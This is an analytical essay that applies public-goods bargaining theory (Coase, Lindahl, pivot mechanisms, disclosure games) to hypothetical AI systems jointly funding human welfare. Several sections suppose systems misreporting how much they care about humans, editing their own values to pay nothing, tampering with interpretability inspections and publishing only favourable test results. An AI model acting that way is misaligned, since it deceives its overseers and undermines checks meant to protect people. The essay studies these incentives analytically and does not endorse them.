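Bargaining in pairs uses up the whole gain once each link between two systems costs more than about 0.03 units. A smaller group that funded human welfare without the rest would also lose. At 0.05 units a link, 400 systems would gain 3,000 units but spend 3,990 on their 79,800 links, and no other group size would gain more than it spent. Doubling the number of systems, with the same stakes, would increase the loss, because the gain would rise from 15,000 to 35,000 units while the cost of pairwise bargaining would quadruple to about 100,000. Forethought recommends spreading power widely while avoiding highly fragmented governance, and these figures illustrate why it might be necessary to do both.

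With a hub, the systems would still keep two thirds of the gain even if each link used up a hundred times as much, or 5 units. The choice of structure can therefore matter more than the speed of the negotiators. Coase saw the same saving in firms, where an administrative decision replaces many separate bargains between the people who supply labour, land and capital.

The 50 units cover only one round of messages, however. Each further round would use another 50, so 300 rounds would use up the entire gain. A hub that proposes equal shares and asks for a yes or no uses very little of the gain, but one that hosts open-ended haggling may use much more.

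### Costs that cheap bargaining creates

When sending an offer takes almost no effort, parties may send too many. Shahidi and colleagues point to job markets, where AI makes it easy to customise applications and employers then struggle to find the right candidate among them. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the congestion harms everyone. If each of the 1,000 systems sent its own funding plan to the other 999, and reading a plan used 0.05 units, each system would use about 50 units on reading, more than three times what it could gain from the deal.

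Many simultaneous negotiations can also mislead the negotiators. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a dozen AI agents requesting a licence for the same work at once. The creator's agent may take this as a sign of high demand and raise its price, so deals that could have benefited both sides fail. Such failures may be harder to detect and correct than those in human negotiations because so many negotiations happen in parallel.

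Sellers may also respond to better buying agents by making prices even harder to understand. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easy, but that the differences largely remained. AI systems negotiating over human welfare could similarly bury exceptions in long contracts, and the other parties would have to use resources to find them.

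Bargaining also requires verifying identities, because one party can create many false ones, known as a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect where agents do the transacting. A hub might then collect 1,000 signatures from far fewer than 1,000 systems that could pay. Cryptographic proofs of identity and fees that discourage mass messages can help, but they bring back some of the transaction costs that AI had removed. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect on welfare will be good, and their forecasts, like Krier's, rest more on economic reasoning than on observed markets of AI agents.

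Whoever runs the hub may have reasons to keep bargaining expensive. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the same paper, Rothschild warns that large platforms could restrict how agents communicate so that users find it hard to leave. He contrasts these walled gardens with an open web in which any agent can deal with any other. In the running example, a hub that every system had to use could charge each of them almost 15 units and the deal would still go through, but the hub's owner would take nearly all the gain. If the owner overestimated the stakes and charged 16, nobody would sign.

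### Free-riding when talk is free

Even if all these costs fell to zero, neighbours harmed by a factory's smoke could still free-ride on one another's payments to the factory. Medema reports that critics raised this objection to Coase as early as 1964 and that Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson later developed it more formally. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Eric Maskin conclude that the Coase theorem holds only if the parties to a bargain can exclude everyone else from its benefits.

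However easy bargaining becomes, an AI system still does better by staying out of an agreement if the others go ahead without it, because they can't exclude it from the benefit of human welfare. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that reduce demand for one another's products when they automate jobs. Even if the firms could negotiate for free, each would still do better by automating, no matter what the others did, so the obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs".

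Defenders of the theorem reply that free-riders conceal how much they want the good, and that concealment is itself a transaction cost, so nobody could free-ride in a world without such costs. This reply, which Medema traces through several decades of debate, addresses a party that pretends not to care, but not a system whose stake of 20 is public knowledge and which declines to sign. Another defence holds that without transaction costs all property rights would be complete, so owners could exclude anyone who hadn't paid. Exclusion may work for a fenced park, but it doesn't work for human welfare.

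Krier treats the two kinds of case alike, blaming transaction costs both for a factory's emissions and for "my unwillingness to fund the local park". He imagines 10,000 residents who form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution, and he concludes that they "solve the collective action problem instantly". These residents have a right to sell, and the coalition can reserve the factory's payment for its members, which gives each resident a reason to join. The main risk is that someone holds out for an absurd price, and Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with this. Systems that fund human welfare receive no such payment, so their position is much closer to that of the people who want a park.

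### Deals that never settle

Parties who all want an agreement may still fail to divide the gain. Coase expected them to agree, since a group that found a $100 bill on the pavement would not tear it up over how to share it. The legal scholar Robert Cooter thought it about equally plausible that they would never agree on the shares. With three or more parties, there may be no division that lasts.

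Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published the standard example in 1981. Two factories, A and B, emit smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. Any two firms can earn more by making a deal, and all three together earn the most if the laundry pays both factories to close.

| Firms in the deal | Their combined profit | Profit of the firm left out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | C: $24,000 |
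| A and C | $31,000 | B: $8,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | A: $3,000 |
| A, B and C | $40,000 | none |

A division is stable only if no pair could do better by leaving. A and B together must therefore receive at least $15,000, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms together need at least $41,000, but they have only $40,000. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core, and *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) shows that the core is empty in this example.

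Suppose that the firms start by giving A $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C can raise their joint profit from $35,250 to $36,000 by dropping A, whose profit falls to $3,000. A can then win C back with a deal that leaves B out, after which B can offer A something better, and so on without end. This gets worse when bargaining costs nothing, because nothing discourages the next offer. The starting rights matter too. If the laundry has a right to clean air, it shuts both factories and keeps the whole $40,000, because the factories could offer it at most $15,000 to stay open and their smoke would cost it $16,000. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, reports Aivazian and Callen's conclusion that nobody can prove the Coase theorem when the core is empty.

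Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a comment published alongside their paper. He calculated what the firms would earn on average if they kept replacing one two-firm deal with another and split each gain equally.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Endless two-firm deals, on average | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 |
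| C pays A and B to close | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 |

All three firms do best in the last row, and Coase thought they would see this. They could then protect the agreement with penalties. A and B would each owe C $10,000 per period if they reopened, and C would owe $20,000 to any firm it left out of a new deal. No firm would then gain by breaking the contract. Aivazian and Callen later objected that penalty clauses do not belong in a world without transaction costs. That is a fair point about the theorem, but it would matter little to AI systems that could bind themselves. They would need to reach the full agreement and sign the penalty clauses before the cycle of offers began.

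Empty cores may also be fairly unusual. Medema cites a calculation by Alex Robson that, if all payoffs are equally likely, bargaining among three parties succeeds five times out of six. The example depends on the $4,000 that the two factories gain by combining. Without it, the minimums would require only $39,000, and the laundry could make a separate deal with each factory.

Transaction costs can make a full agreement less stable or more stable. Guzzini and Palestrini show that an empty core becomes more likely if the cost of a deal rises faster than the number of parties, as it does when they bargain in pairs, because the largest agreement then has the highest cost per party. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parties, as it does when they bargain through a hub, it doesn't affect whether the core is empty. They also find that the full agreement becomes stable, once reached,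 if breaking deals damages a party's reputation enough. AI systems might benefit from this effect if they could easily keep reliable records of one another's broken deals, although Guzzini and Palestrini caution that the parties may never reach the full agreement.

The danger among AI systems seems greatest when they have several projects to choose from. Suppose three equal blocs would gain 15,000 units by funding human welfare together, but any two could instead fund a project worth 12,000 to those two alone. A stable agreement would have to give every pair at least 12,000, which requires 18,000 in total, more than the 15,000 they would gain from funding human welfare.

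The running example has no rival project, and equal shares pass the test. If 900 systems broke away and funded human welfare themselves, each would contribute about 5.56 units instead of 5, so they would have no reason to leave. But the test assumes that systems that leave benefit only from what they fund, while a free-rider also benefits from what others fund. To keep every system from leaving in the expectation that the others would carry on, each would need a net gain of 20 under the agreement. That would require 20,000 in total, but only 15,000 is available.

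## Dividing the cost when preferences are hidden

Equal shares of 5 units suit every system in the running example because each has a stake of 20. Suppose instead that 900 systems have stakes of 22 and the other 100 have stakes of 2. The stakes still total 20,000, but each of the 100 would lose 3 units by contributing 5. If every system contributed a quarter of its stake, the 900 would give 5.5 each and the 100 would give 0.5 each, which raises the same 5,000 units and leaves every system better off. But this requires finding out each system's stake, and a system with a stake of 22 could keep 5 more units by passing for one with a stake of 2.

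### Lindahl's personal prices

The economist Erik Lindahl worked out the general form of this division in 1919. A coordinator gives each party a price per unit of the public good, and the prices add up to the cost of a unit. Each party then says how much it would want at its price. If some want more than others, the coordinator raises their prices, lowers the other prices and asks again, until all want the same amount. Each party's price then equals its marginal benefit, so the marginal benefits add up to the cost of a unit. This meets Samuelson's condition, so the group buys the efficient amount.

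Lindahl had in mind goods that come in larger or smaller amounts, so suppose that the 1,000 systems can spend any amount on humans and that each has utility

u = x + 20 ln G

where x is what the system keeps for itself and G is what all of them together spend on humans. One more unit for humans is worth 20/G to each system. A system acting alone stops giving once this falls to 1, so uncoordinated spending is 20 units in total, or 0.02 per system. The efficient level is the one at which 1,000 × 20/G equals 1, which is 20,000 units. Each system's Lindahl price is then 20/20,000, or 0.001 per unit. At that price it wants exactly 20,000 units and pays 20 for them. Each system ends up about 118 units better off than without coordination.

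Now suppose one system falsely reports that it doesn't care about humans at all. Its price drops to zero and the other 999 settle on 19,980 units. The system saves 20 units and loses 20 × ln(20,000/19,980), or about 0.02, so the saving is about a thousand times the loss. In a group of two, the same lie would still save 20, but the liar would lose 13.9 because the spending would halve.

With these preferences, a system's bill equals the strength of concern it reports, so a report works exactly like a donation. If every system reports whatever suits it best, total spending falls back to 20 units. Lindahl's scheme divides the cost well when the coordinator already knows what the parties want, but otherwise the free-rider problem returns.

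### Charging systems for their effect on others

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to make honest reporting in each party's interest. Under their approach, a party's report affects its own bill only if it changes the group's decision. In the best-known version, the pivot mechanism, each of the 1,000 systems reports its stake. If the reports add up to at least 5,000, the project goes ahead and each system pays an equal share of 5. A system is pivotal if the decision would have been different had it reported exactly 5, the stake at which it is indifferent to the project. A pivotal system pays a surcharge equal to the net loss that its report caused the others.

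In the running example, the reports total 20,000. If a system claims a stake of 0, the total falls to 19,980, but the project still goes ahead and the system still pays 5, so it gains nothing by lying. No system is pivotal, so none pays a surcharge, and the mechanism collects exactly 5,000 units.

Surcharges appear in smaller or more divided groups. Suppose that three systems consider a project that costs 15.

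| Stake | Equal share | Surcharge | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The stakes add up to 19, so the project is worth its cost. The first two systems value it at 5 in total but must pay 10, so together they lose 5. The project goes ahead only because of the third system's report, so the third system pays a surcharge equal to their loss. It can't reduce the surcharge by reporting a lower stake, because any report above 10 leads to the same bill, and any report below 10 stops the project, which would have gained it 4.

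Participation has to be compulsory, because the first two systems would refuse if they could, as would the 100 systems with stakes of 2 in the larger group. Exempting systems that report less than 5 doesn't help, because then every system would report less than 5. A system can even have to pay when nothing gets built. If the three stakes were 0, 6 and 8, they would total 14 and the project would fail. The other two systems value it at 14 and their shares come to only 10, so the system with no concern for humans has deprived them of a net gain of 4 units and must pay that much. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a revised mechanism that shares the cost differently and is meant for a government with the power to tax.

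Compulsion does have one advantage among AI systems, which is that a system can't escape payment by editing its own values. Under Lindahl's scheme, a system could do this, as Forethought fears, and then honestly report zero and pay nothing, but under the pivot mechanism it would still owe its 5 units.

The pivot mechanism is also vulnerable to groups that lie together. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) uses as its central example a good that costs 4 per person, which some people value at 10, some at 3 and some at 0. Those who value it at 3 lose 1 whenever the group buys it, yet their honest reports help get it bought. No individual report matters much, but together these people can block the purchase by claiming to value it at 0.

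The same thing can happen here. Suppose 300 systems have stakes of 10 and 700 have stakes of 4. The total is 5,800, so the project is worth funding, but at equal shares each of the 700 loses 1 unit. If one of them reports 0, the total is 5,796 and nothing changes. If all 700 report 0, the total is 3,000, the project fails, and none of them owes a surcharge because no single report changed the outcome. Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that, for an all-or-nothing good, a rule that such groups can't manipulate can depend on how many parties favour the project but not on how strongly they favour it. They also require that the rule treat parties alike and work whatever the parties believe about one another. A majority vote would reject the project by 700 to 300. Easy communication helps systems organise this kind of lie, so better coordination could make the mechanism work worse.

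### Where the surcharges go

In the three-system example, the mechanism collects 20 units for a project that costs 15. It can't return the extra 5 to the first two systems because a refund would give them a reason to lie, so the money has to leave the group. If the first two systems shared the 5, each would receive 2.5. But if the system with a stake of 3 reported 0, the third system's surcharge would rise from 5 to 8, and each refund would rise to 4.

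Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that if honesty must be each party's best choice whatever the others report, no mechanism can always make the efficient decision and also collect exactly what the project costs. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that a milder requirement doesn't help much. Honesty then has to be best only when the others are honest, but it must stay best no matter how likely the various stakes are, and the mechanism must treat all parties alike.

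To illustrate his argument with the running example, suppose that two systems have stakes of 4,998.75 each and the other 998 have none.

- If all 1,000 systems had the huge stake, they would each pay 5. Now switch them to a stake of zero one at a time. While at least two others still have huge stakes, the switch doesn't affect the decision, so it can't affect the bill of the system that switches. The 998 must therefore still pay 5 each.
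- Either of the two remaining systems could claim a stake of 2.5, and the project would still go ahead. A system whose stake really was 2.5 would never pay more than that, because it could report zero, stop the project and pay nothing. So neither of the two will pay more than 2.5.

The bills come to at most 4,995 units, which leaves the project 5 units short.

For large groups the surplus is usually small. A system is pivotal only if the total of the reports is closer to the cost of 5,000 than its own stake is to 5. If no stake exceeds 40, the total must fall within 35 units of the cost, which rarely happens with 1,000 systems. Green and Laffont found that the average surplus per party approaches zero as the group grows, and Hellwig shows that the total surplus probably does too. The surplus is therefore a minor objection to the pivot mechanism compared with its use of compulsion.

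### Agreeing before the stakes are known

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed, also in 1979, how to balance the budget exactly. Their mechanism rewards each party for the average effect of its report on the others, calculated from the probabilities of the possible stakes. Suppose two systems consider a project that costs 10, and each has a stake of either 0 or 12 with equal probability. They start with shares of 5 each. A system that reports 0 leaves the other with an average gain of 3.5, because the project then goes ahead only if the other wants it. A system that reports 12 guarantees the project, which leaves the other with an average gain of 1. If the reports differ, the system that reported 12 pays the other the difference of 2.5.

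| Reports | Project | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | goes ahead | 5 and 5 |
| 12 and 0 | goes ahead | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| 0 and 0 | does not go ahead | 0 and 0 |

The payments always cover the cost exactly. A system with a stake of 12 can expect to gain 5.75 if it tells the truth and 4.75 if it claims a stake of 0. A system with a stake of 0 can expect to lose 1.25 if it tells the truth and 6.25 if it lies. Honesty is therefore best, but only for a system that expects the other to be honest and estimates the odds correctly.

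Participation in the mechanism can't be voluntary, because a system that already knows its stake is 0 expects to lose 1.25 units and will refuse to join. No other set of payments fixes this. If a system with a stake of 0 must expect to lose nothing, then one with a stake of 12 could claim a stake of 0 and expect to gain at least 6, since the project would go ahead half the time. It must expect to gain at least as much by reporting its true stake. The two systems would then have to gain at least 6 in total on average, but the project produces an average gain of only 4.5.

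If the systems sign before they learn their stakes, each expects to gain 2.25, so both will agree. Timing also matters in Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018), where a polluter makes an offer to someone its pollution would harm. The two reach the efficient deal if the victim learns the extent of the harm only after signing, but they may not if the victim knows beforehand. AI systems could perhaps use this approach if a parent system signed on behalf of its successors before it knew how much each would care about humans. It would not work for systems that already exist and know what they want.

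### When any system can refuse

Hidden preferences and a right to refuse cause much more trouble when there are many parties. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose, and one party's value reveals nothing about another's. They prove, under very mild conditions, that the chance of approving a worthwhile project falls to zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, the project fails even though everybody knows it is worthwhile.

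*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) gives the reason. A party that understates its value pays less but makes the project a little less likely. As the group grows, one report has less effect on the outcome, while an honest report costs as much as before. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky) finds that group members have the most influence under simple majority rule. Even then, a member of an evenly split group of 1,000 changes the outcome only about 2.5 percent of the time. A system with a stake of 20 would pay 0.5 units for that much influence, a tenth of its share.

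A formula in Hellwig's later paper makes this exact. Let Q(s) be the chance that the project goes ahead when a system reports a stake of s, and let T(s) be what that system expects to pay. If honesty is to be its best choice, and stakes are independent, then

T(s) = T(0) + s × Q(s) − (the area under Q between 0 and s)

If the system's report has no effect on the decision, Q is the same at every stake, the last two terms cancel, and every system pays T(0). But a system with a stake of 0 will not agree to pay anything, so T(0) can't be above zero and the mechanism can't collect anything from anyone.

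Suppose each system's stake is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40, which keeps the average at 20. Averaged over these stakes, the formula implies that a system with stake s adds 2s − 40 to what the group can collect when the project goes ahead. A stake of 30 adds 20 units, but a stake of 10 subtracts 20, because going ahead when some reports are low makes a low report more attractive to everyone else. These amounts average zero, and for 1,000 systems their total has a standard deviation of about 730 units. To cover a cost of 5,000, the total would have to be almost seven standard deviations above its average. The chance of that is far below one in a billion, even though the stakes add up to about 20,000.

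### A cost that does not grow with the group

Mailath and Postlewaite's result concerns projects whose cost grows with the number of parties, such as a factory that must compensate every resident. The cost of sustaining humans need not grow with the number of AI systems. If 5,000 units are enough to sustain humans, they are enough whether there are a thousand systems or a million.

Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, studies this case. He keeps the hidden preferences and the right to refuse, but assumes that neither the cost of the good nor each party's benefit from it depends on the number of parties. As the group grows, the amount it can provide approaches the efficient amount, as long as the efficient amount has an upper limit. A fixed project of 5,000 units meets that condition. In the example with stakes between 0 and 40, the amount the systems can collect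 grows with the square root of their number, so a large enough group can cover a fixed cost. The table closely approximates the highest chance of funding that any voluntary mechanism could achieve.

| Number of systems | Cost of 5 units per system | Fixed cost of 5,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 0% |
| 100 | 4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 4% |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | 57% |
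| 1,000,000 | almost 0% | 89% |

So the pessimistic theorem doesn't rule out voluntary funding of human welfare, but a fixed cost doesn't help a group of only 1,000 systems. The group would need about 74,000 systems for a 50 percent chance of success and about 1.2 million for a 90 percent chance.

The extra systems must also bring extra concern. If dividing existing systems only splits their stakes, the cost is always a quarter of the total stakes, and the chances of funding are the same as in the column for a cost of 5 units per system, where that ratio also holds. Dividing power more finely would then make voluntary funding less likely.

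If spending can grow without limit, adding more systems helps only in part. Hellwig (2001), in *The Impact of the Number of Participants on the Provision of a Public Good*, an earlier version of the same work, finds that for some common types of benefit and cost, spending can become large in absolute terms while approaching zero as a share of the efficient amount. The example with utility x + 20 ln G is a borderline case, so it probably behaves similarly. Each extra system raises the efficient amount by 20 units, and voluntary spending would fall further behind.

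These figures are bleak because a system's stake might be close to zero. If everyone knows that no stake is below 5, the group can charge each system 5 without asking about its stake, and all of them will accept. Hidden preferences cause no trouble in the original running example, where every stake is known to be 20. The minimum stake can be lower in a larger group, since 10,000 systems would need to pay only half a unit each. A guarantee that every system cares a little could therefore be more useful than a high average stake.

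Without such a floor, a little compulsion achieves a lot. If stakes were spread evenly between 0 and 40, about 125 of the 1,000 systems would have stakes below 5. Making everyone pay an equal share would leave those systems worse off by about 312 units in total, but the group would gain about 15,000 overall. A voluntary mechanism fails because every system can claim to be one of the 125. An outsider could replace the compulsion by covering whatever the systems wouldn't pay, but if the project always went ahead, voluntary payments would average zero and the outsider would have to cover the whole 5,000.

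### Stakes that resemble one another

Mailath and Postlewaite also assume that one party's value reveals nothing about another's, which may not hold for AI systems trained by similar methods on similar data. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows how much this assumption matters. In the simplest version of his model, a plant either harms a resident or doesn't, and a hidden common factor makes residents' outcomes similar. One possible mechanism pays residents only if all of them report harm. In a large group, an unharmed resident thinks it very unlikely that everyone else is harmed, and so has almost nothing to gain by falsely reporting harm. With enough residents, the plant operates whenever it is worthwhile, and nobody has to accept an expected loss.

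The mediator who runs this scheme must be able to make rare, very large payments and recover the money at other times. If the accounts must balance every time, Pesendorfer finds only that the chance of going ahead stays above zero.

Related schemes that charge parties according to how their reports fit the overall pattern can be fragile. Bierbrauer and Hellwig construct one for the good that costs 4 per person. The share of people who value it at 3 is either 20 percent or 60 percent, with equal odds, and the payments lead everyone to report honestly. If the odds are actually one to two, a person who values the good at 10 expects to pay about 6 for reporting honestly and 2.8 for claiming a value of 3. The designer of such a scheme for AI systems would therefore need to know quite precisely what the systems believed about one another. Similar training makes the stakes easier to guess, but the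 designer would still need good estimates of how similar the systems are.

### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which homeowners who might allow a building project each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. This is supposed to make honest reporting the best strategy, because overstating might kill the deal, and if the deal succeeds everyone receives the same clearing price, so "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

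Suppose that 100 homeowners each have a true minimum price, equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $40,000, and that the project is worth $3 million to the developer. The minimums total about $2 million, so the project should go ahead. But if everyone must agree and receive the same price, that price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, who on average wants about $39,600. The club therefore asks for $3.96 million, and the developer refuses. Even with honest owners, the deal succeeds only if all 100 would accept $30,000, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

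They also have some reason not to be honest. As Krier argues, most owners can't change the price by padding their number. But the owner whose number sets the price can raise it, and no owner can rule out being that one beforehand. Paying each owner what they asked for would bring the total closer to $2 million if they were honest, but then every owner would gain by padding. Neeman reports a 1989 proof by Rafael Rob that such exaggeration blocks production when a firm must compensate every one of many residents, and fast software doesn't change that.

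A club that funds human welfare has the reverse problem. If 1,000 systems with stakes between 0 and 40 units all had to contribute the same amount, that amount could not exceed the lowest stake, which would average about 0.04 units. The club would raise about 40 of the 5,000 units it needed.

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices anyway and adds two safeguards. Owners who repeatedly make very high claims lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the price they claim, and a coalition that vetoes a project must compensate anyone the veto harms. These safeguards may well help, but they work by weakening the right to refuse. An owner who honestly places a high value on the neighbourhood would also pay the fee, and could reduce it by understating that value. The fee discourages high claims only if members can't leave the club to avoid it, and in that case the club is no longer voluntary.

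Neeman's analysis supports weakening that right. If residents may veto all pollution, they exaggerate the harm, and if the firm may pollute freely, they understate it to pay less for a reduction. A right somewhere in between can balance these incentives. In one example with fifteen residents, voluntary bargaining is fully efficient only if the firm has the right to operate at any level up to a limit between 53.1 and 53.8 percent of capacity. After a slight change to the residents' and firm's preferences, no limit achieves this. Compulsory arbitration can then be used instead, and under some further assumptions the total loss it must force on anyone shrinks rapidly toward zero as the group grows.

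For AI systems, the equivalent would be a default under which they already owed humans something and bargained over the rest. Someone would have to establish that default, and a system that cared little about humans would prefer a default of zero.

### Why greater intelligence does not help

The results on voluntary funding cover even procedures that nobody has invented yet, so they leave little room for very intelligent systems to find a better one than these. The reason is an argument that economists call the revelation principle. Suppose the parties bargain by any method, with any number of rounds, bluffs and counteroffers, and each plays as well as it can. A program could instead collect each party's true stake and play the whole negotiation on its behalf, exactly as that party would have done. No party would gain by lying to the program, since a lie would only make the program play worse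 for it. A simple procedure with honest reports could therefore achieve whatever the negotiation could, which means that a limit on all such simple procedures also applies to every form of bargaining.

The mathematics already assumes that the parties calculate perfectly. A less capable system might tell the truth because it didn't notice that lying would save it 20 units, while a more capable one would notice and lie more convincingly. Honesty for its own sake would help, but that depends on what a system values rather than how capable it is.

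The limits also assume that one system's refusal stops the project for everyone, which gives a reluctant system some reason to agree. A system that expected the others to fund human welfare without it would be even harder to recruit. The limits could loosen if their assumptions changed, for instance if systems could inspect one another's minds and no longer had to ask what each had at stake.

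## Reading preferences directly

The results on hidden preferences apply to groups that must ask their members what they value. AI systems might not need to ask, because a system could let the others inspect its code, or the weights that determine how its neural network behaves, and work out what it values.

*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* describes laboratory experiments that used brain scans to estimate how much participants valued a public good. According to Reason's *A Solution to the Free Rider Problem*, the experimenters penalised participants when the scans suggested they were lying, and those who had learned the rules told the truth 98 percent of the time.

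The inspection doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 systems have a stake of 40 and the other 500 have a stake of 0, and an inspection identifies a system's stake correctly only 60 percent of the time. Each system that reports 40 pays 10 units, which raises the 5,000 if every system reports honestly. A system that reports 0 pays 30 if the inspection indicates 40 and receives 20 if it indicates 0. On average, a system with a stake of 0 breaks even by reporting 0, while a system with a stake of 40 pays 10, the same as it would pay for reporting honestly. Slightly larger penalties and rewards would make lying worse than honesty for the system with a stake of 40.

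The systems must accept these terms before the inspection and be unable to back out afterwards, because an honest system with no concern for humans will owe 30 units in 40 percent of cases. They must also be unable to tamper with the result. An AI system might be able to change what an inspector finds, whereas people can't easily rearrange their brain activity to fool a scanner.

### What a system would have to prove

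To set a system's contribution, the others need to know how much it would give up for a given gain in human welfare, such as 2 units or 20, in situations it has never met and with far more resources than it has now. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, has no established way to measure this. The others would learn little from finding that the system's network represents human welfare, since a system that wanted to exploit humans would need to represent their welfare too. They could offer the system test choices instead, but if it knows that the results will determine its contribution, it has a reason to choose as though it cared less.

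They also need to know that the system they inspected is the one that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that a system must somehow demonstrate that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. A cryptographic fingerprint could confirm that the weights on a particular machine match those the others inspected. But a system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and the software around it, and a different system might control the resources.

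DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system or human institution had the transparency their proposals required. They doubted that systems from different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) still says that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. The strongest reply to the results on hidden preferences therefore relies on technology that does not yet exist, although those results do not rule it out.

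Even good tests can mislead if a system chooses which results to publish. Suppose a test wrongly reports a low stake one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a system that runs it 22 times in private has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one false result to show the others. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study someone who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and reveal only some of the outcomes. If the audience is unsure enough how many extra experiments are possible, and selective disclosure could benefit that person, they can't get the full benefit of committing to the first experiment. AI systems would therefore need to let others run the tests, or record every test in a log they can't alter.

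Inspecting preferences also adds to the deal's transaction costs. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) analyses a coordinator who pays for a public good and can check, at a cost, how much each party values it. Except in a range where it treats different claims alike, the coordinator buys too little of the good, and the shortfall grows with the cost of checking.

### Treating silence as evidence

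The others might not have to inspect every system if they could draw conclusions from a refusal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box contains and may say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller labels a box as having at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. The buyer should presume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

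Unlike a seller, who wants to look good, a system that must pay according to its stake has an incentive to look indifferent, so the others should presume that its stake is high unless it proves otherwise. Suppose there are 200 systems at each of five stakes, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each is meant to pay a quarter of its stake. If a system doesn't reveal its stake, the coordinator charges it a quarter of the average stake among all the systems that don't.

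| Stakes of the silent systems | Average stake | Bill for silence | Who does better by proving its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 and 10 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 30, 40 | 35 | 8.75 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | none |

Each time a system proves its stake, those that stay silent must contribute more, until the only silent systems left are those with the highest stake, which gain nothing by proving it. The coordinator then knows every stake and collects exactly 5,000 units.

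But Grossman's buyer can punish silence by offering less for the apples. A silent AI system still benefits from human welfare, so the coordinator can punish it only by charging it. If silent systems pay nothing, a system with a stake of 40 saves 10 units by staying silent, and a system with a stake of 0 gains nothing by proving that its stake is 0. All 1,000 systems can then stay silent, leaving the fund with nothing.

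A coordinator that can charge every system could fund the project by billing equal shares, so proof of their stakes only prevents losses for systems with low stakes. Where participation is voluntary, proof helps if a single refusal stops the project, because a system with a stake of 40 would rather prove it, pay 10 and gain 30 than refuse and gain nothing. Proof overcomes the earlier limits on voluntary bargaining, which arose because systems could pretend to care less than they did. But a system may still refuse if it expects the others to go ahead without it.

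Proving a low stake may also be harder than proving a high one. A seller can show that a box contains at least three apples by taking out three, but to show that it contains at most three, the seller has to open the whole box. A system trying to prove that it hardly cares about humans must show that no part of it cares more. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller withholds evidence. In a variant where the buyer can absorb only some of the evidence, the seller presents the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If inspectors could examine only part of a huge network, they would have to assume the reverse, that the rest cares at least as much as the most caring part they had seen.

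Some honest systems may be unable to prove their stakes. Suppose this is true of half the systems at each of the five stakes, and the coordinator can't tell which half. Systems with stakes of 30 and 40 that could prove them can now stay silent and pass for systems that can't. The average stake of the silent systems settles at about 24.3, and each pays about 6.1 units. The fund still raises 5,000, but a system with a stake of 40 saves almost 4 units by staying silent, and a system that has no concern for humans but can't prove it loses 6.1.

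### Disclosure with conditions attached

A system might also refuse inspection because it fears how others will use what they learn. A coordinator who knew every system's stake could charge each one almost the full value of its stake and keep the surplus. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the party that receives the information would use it to take the whole gain. In these cases, the argument that silence reveals everything is no longer enough to predict the outcome. In some equilibria, the party with the evidence does worse than it would if it couldn't show the evidence to anyone.

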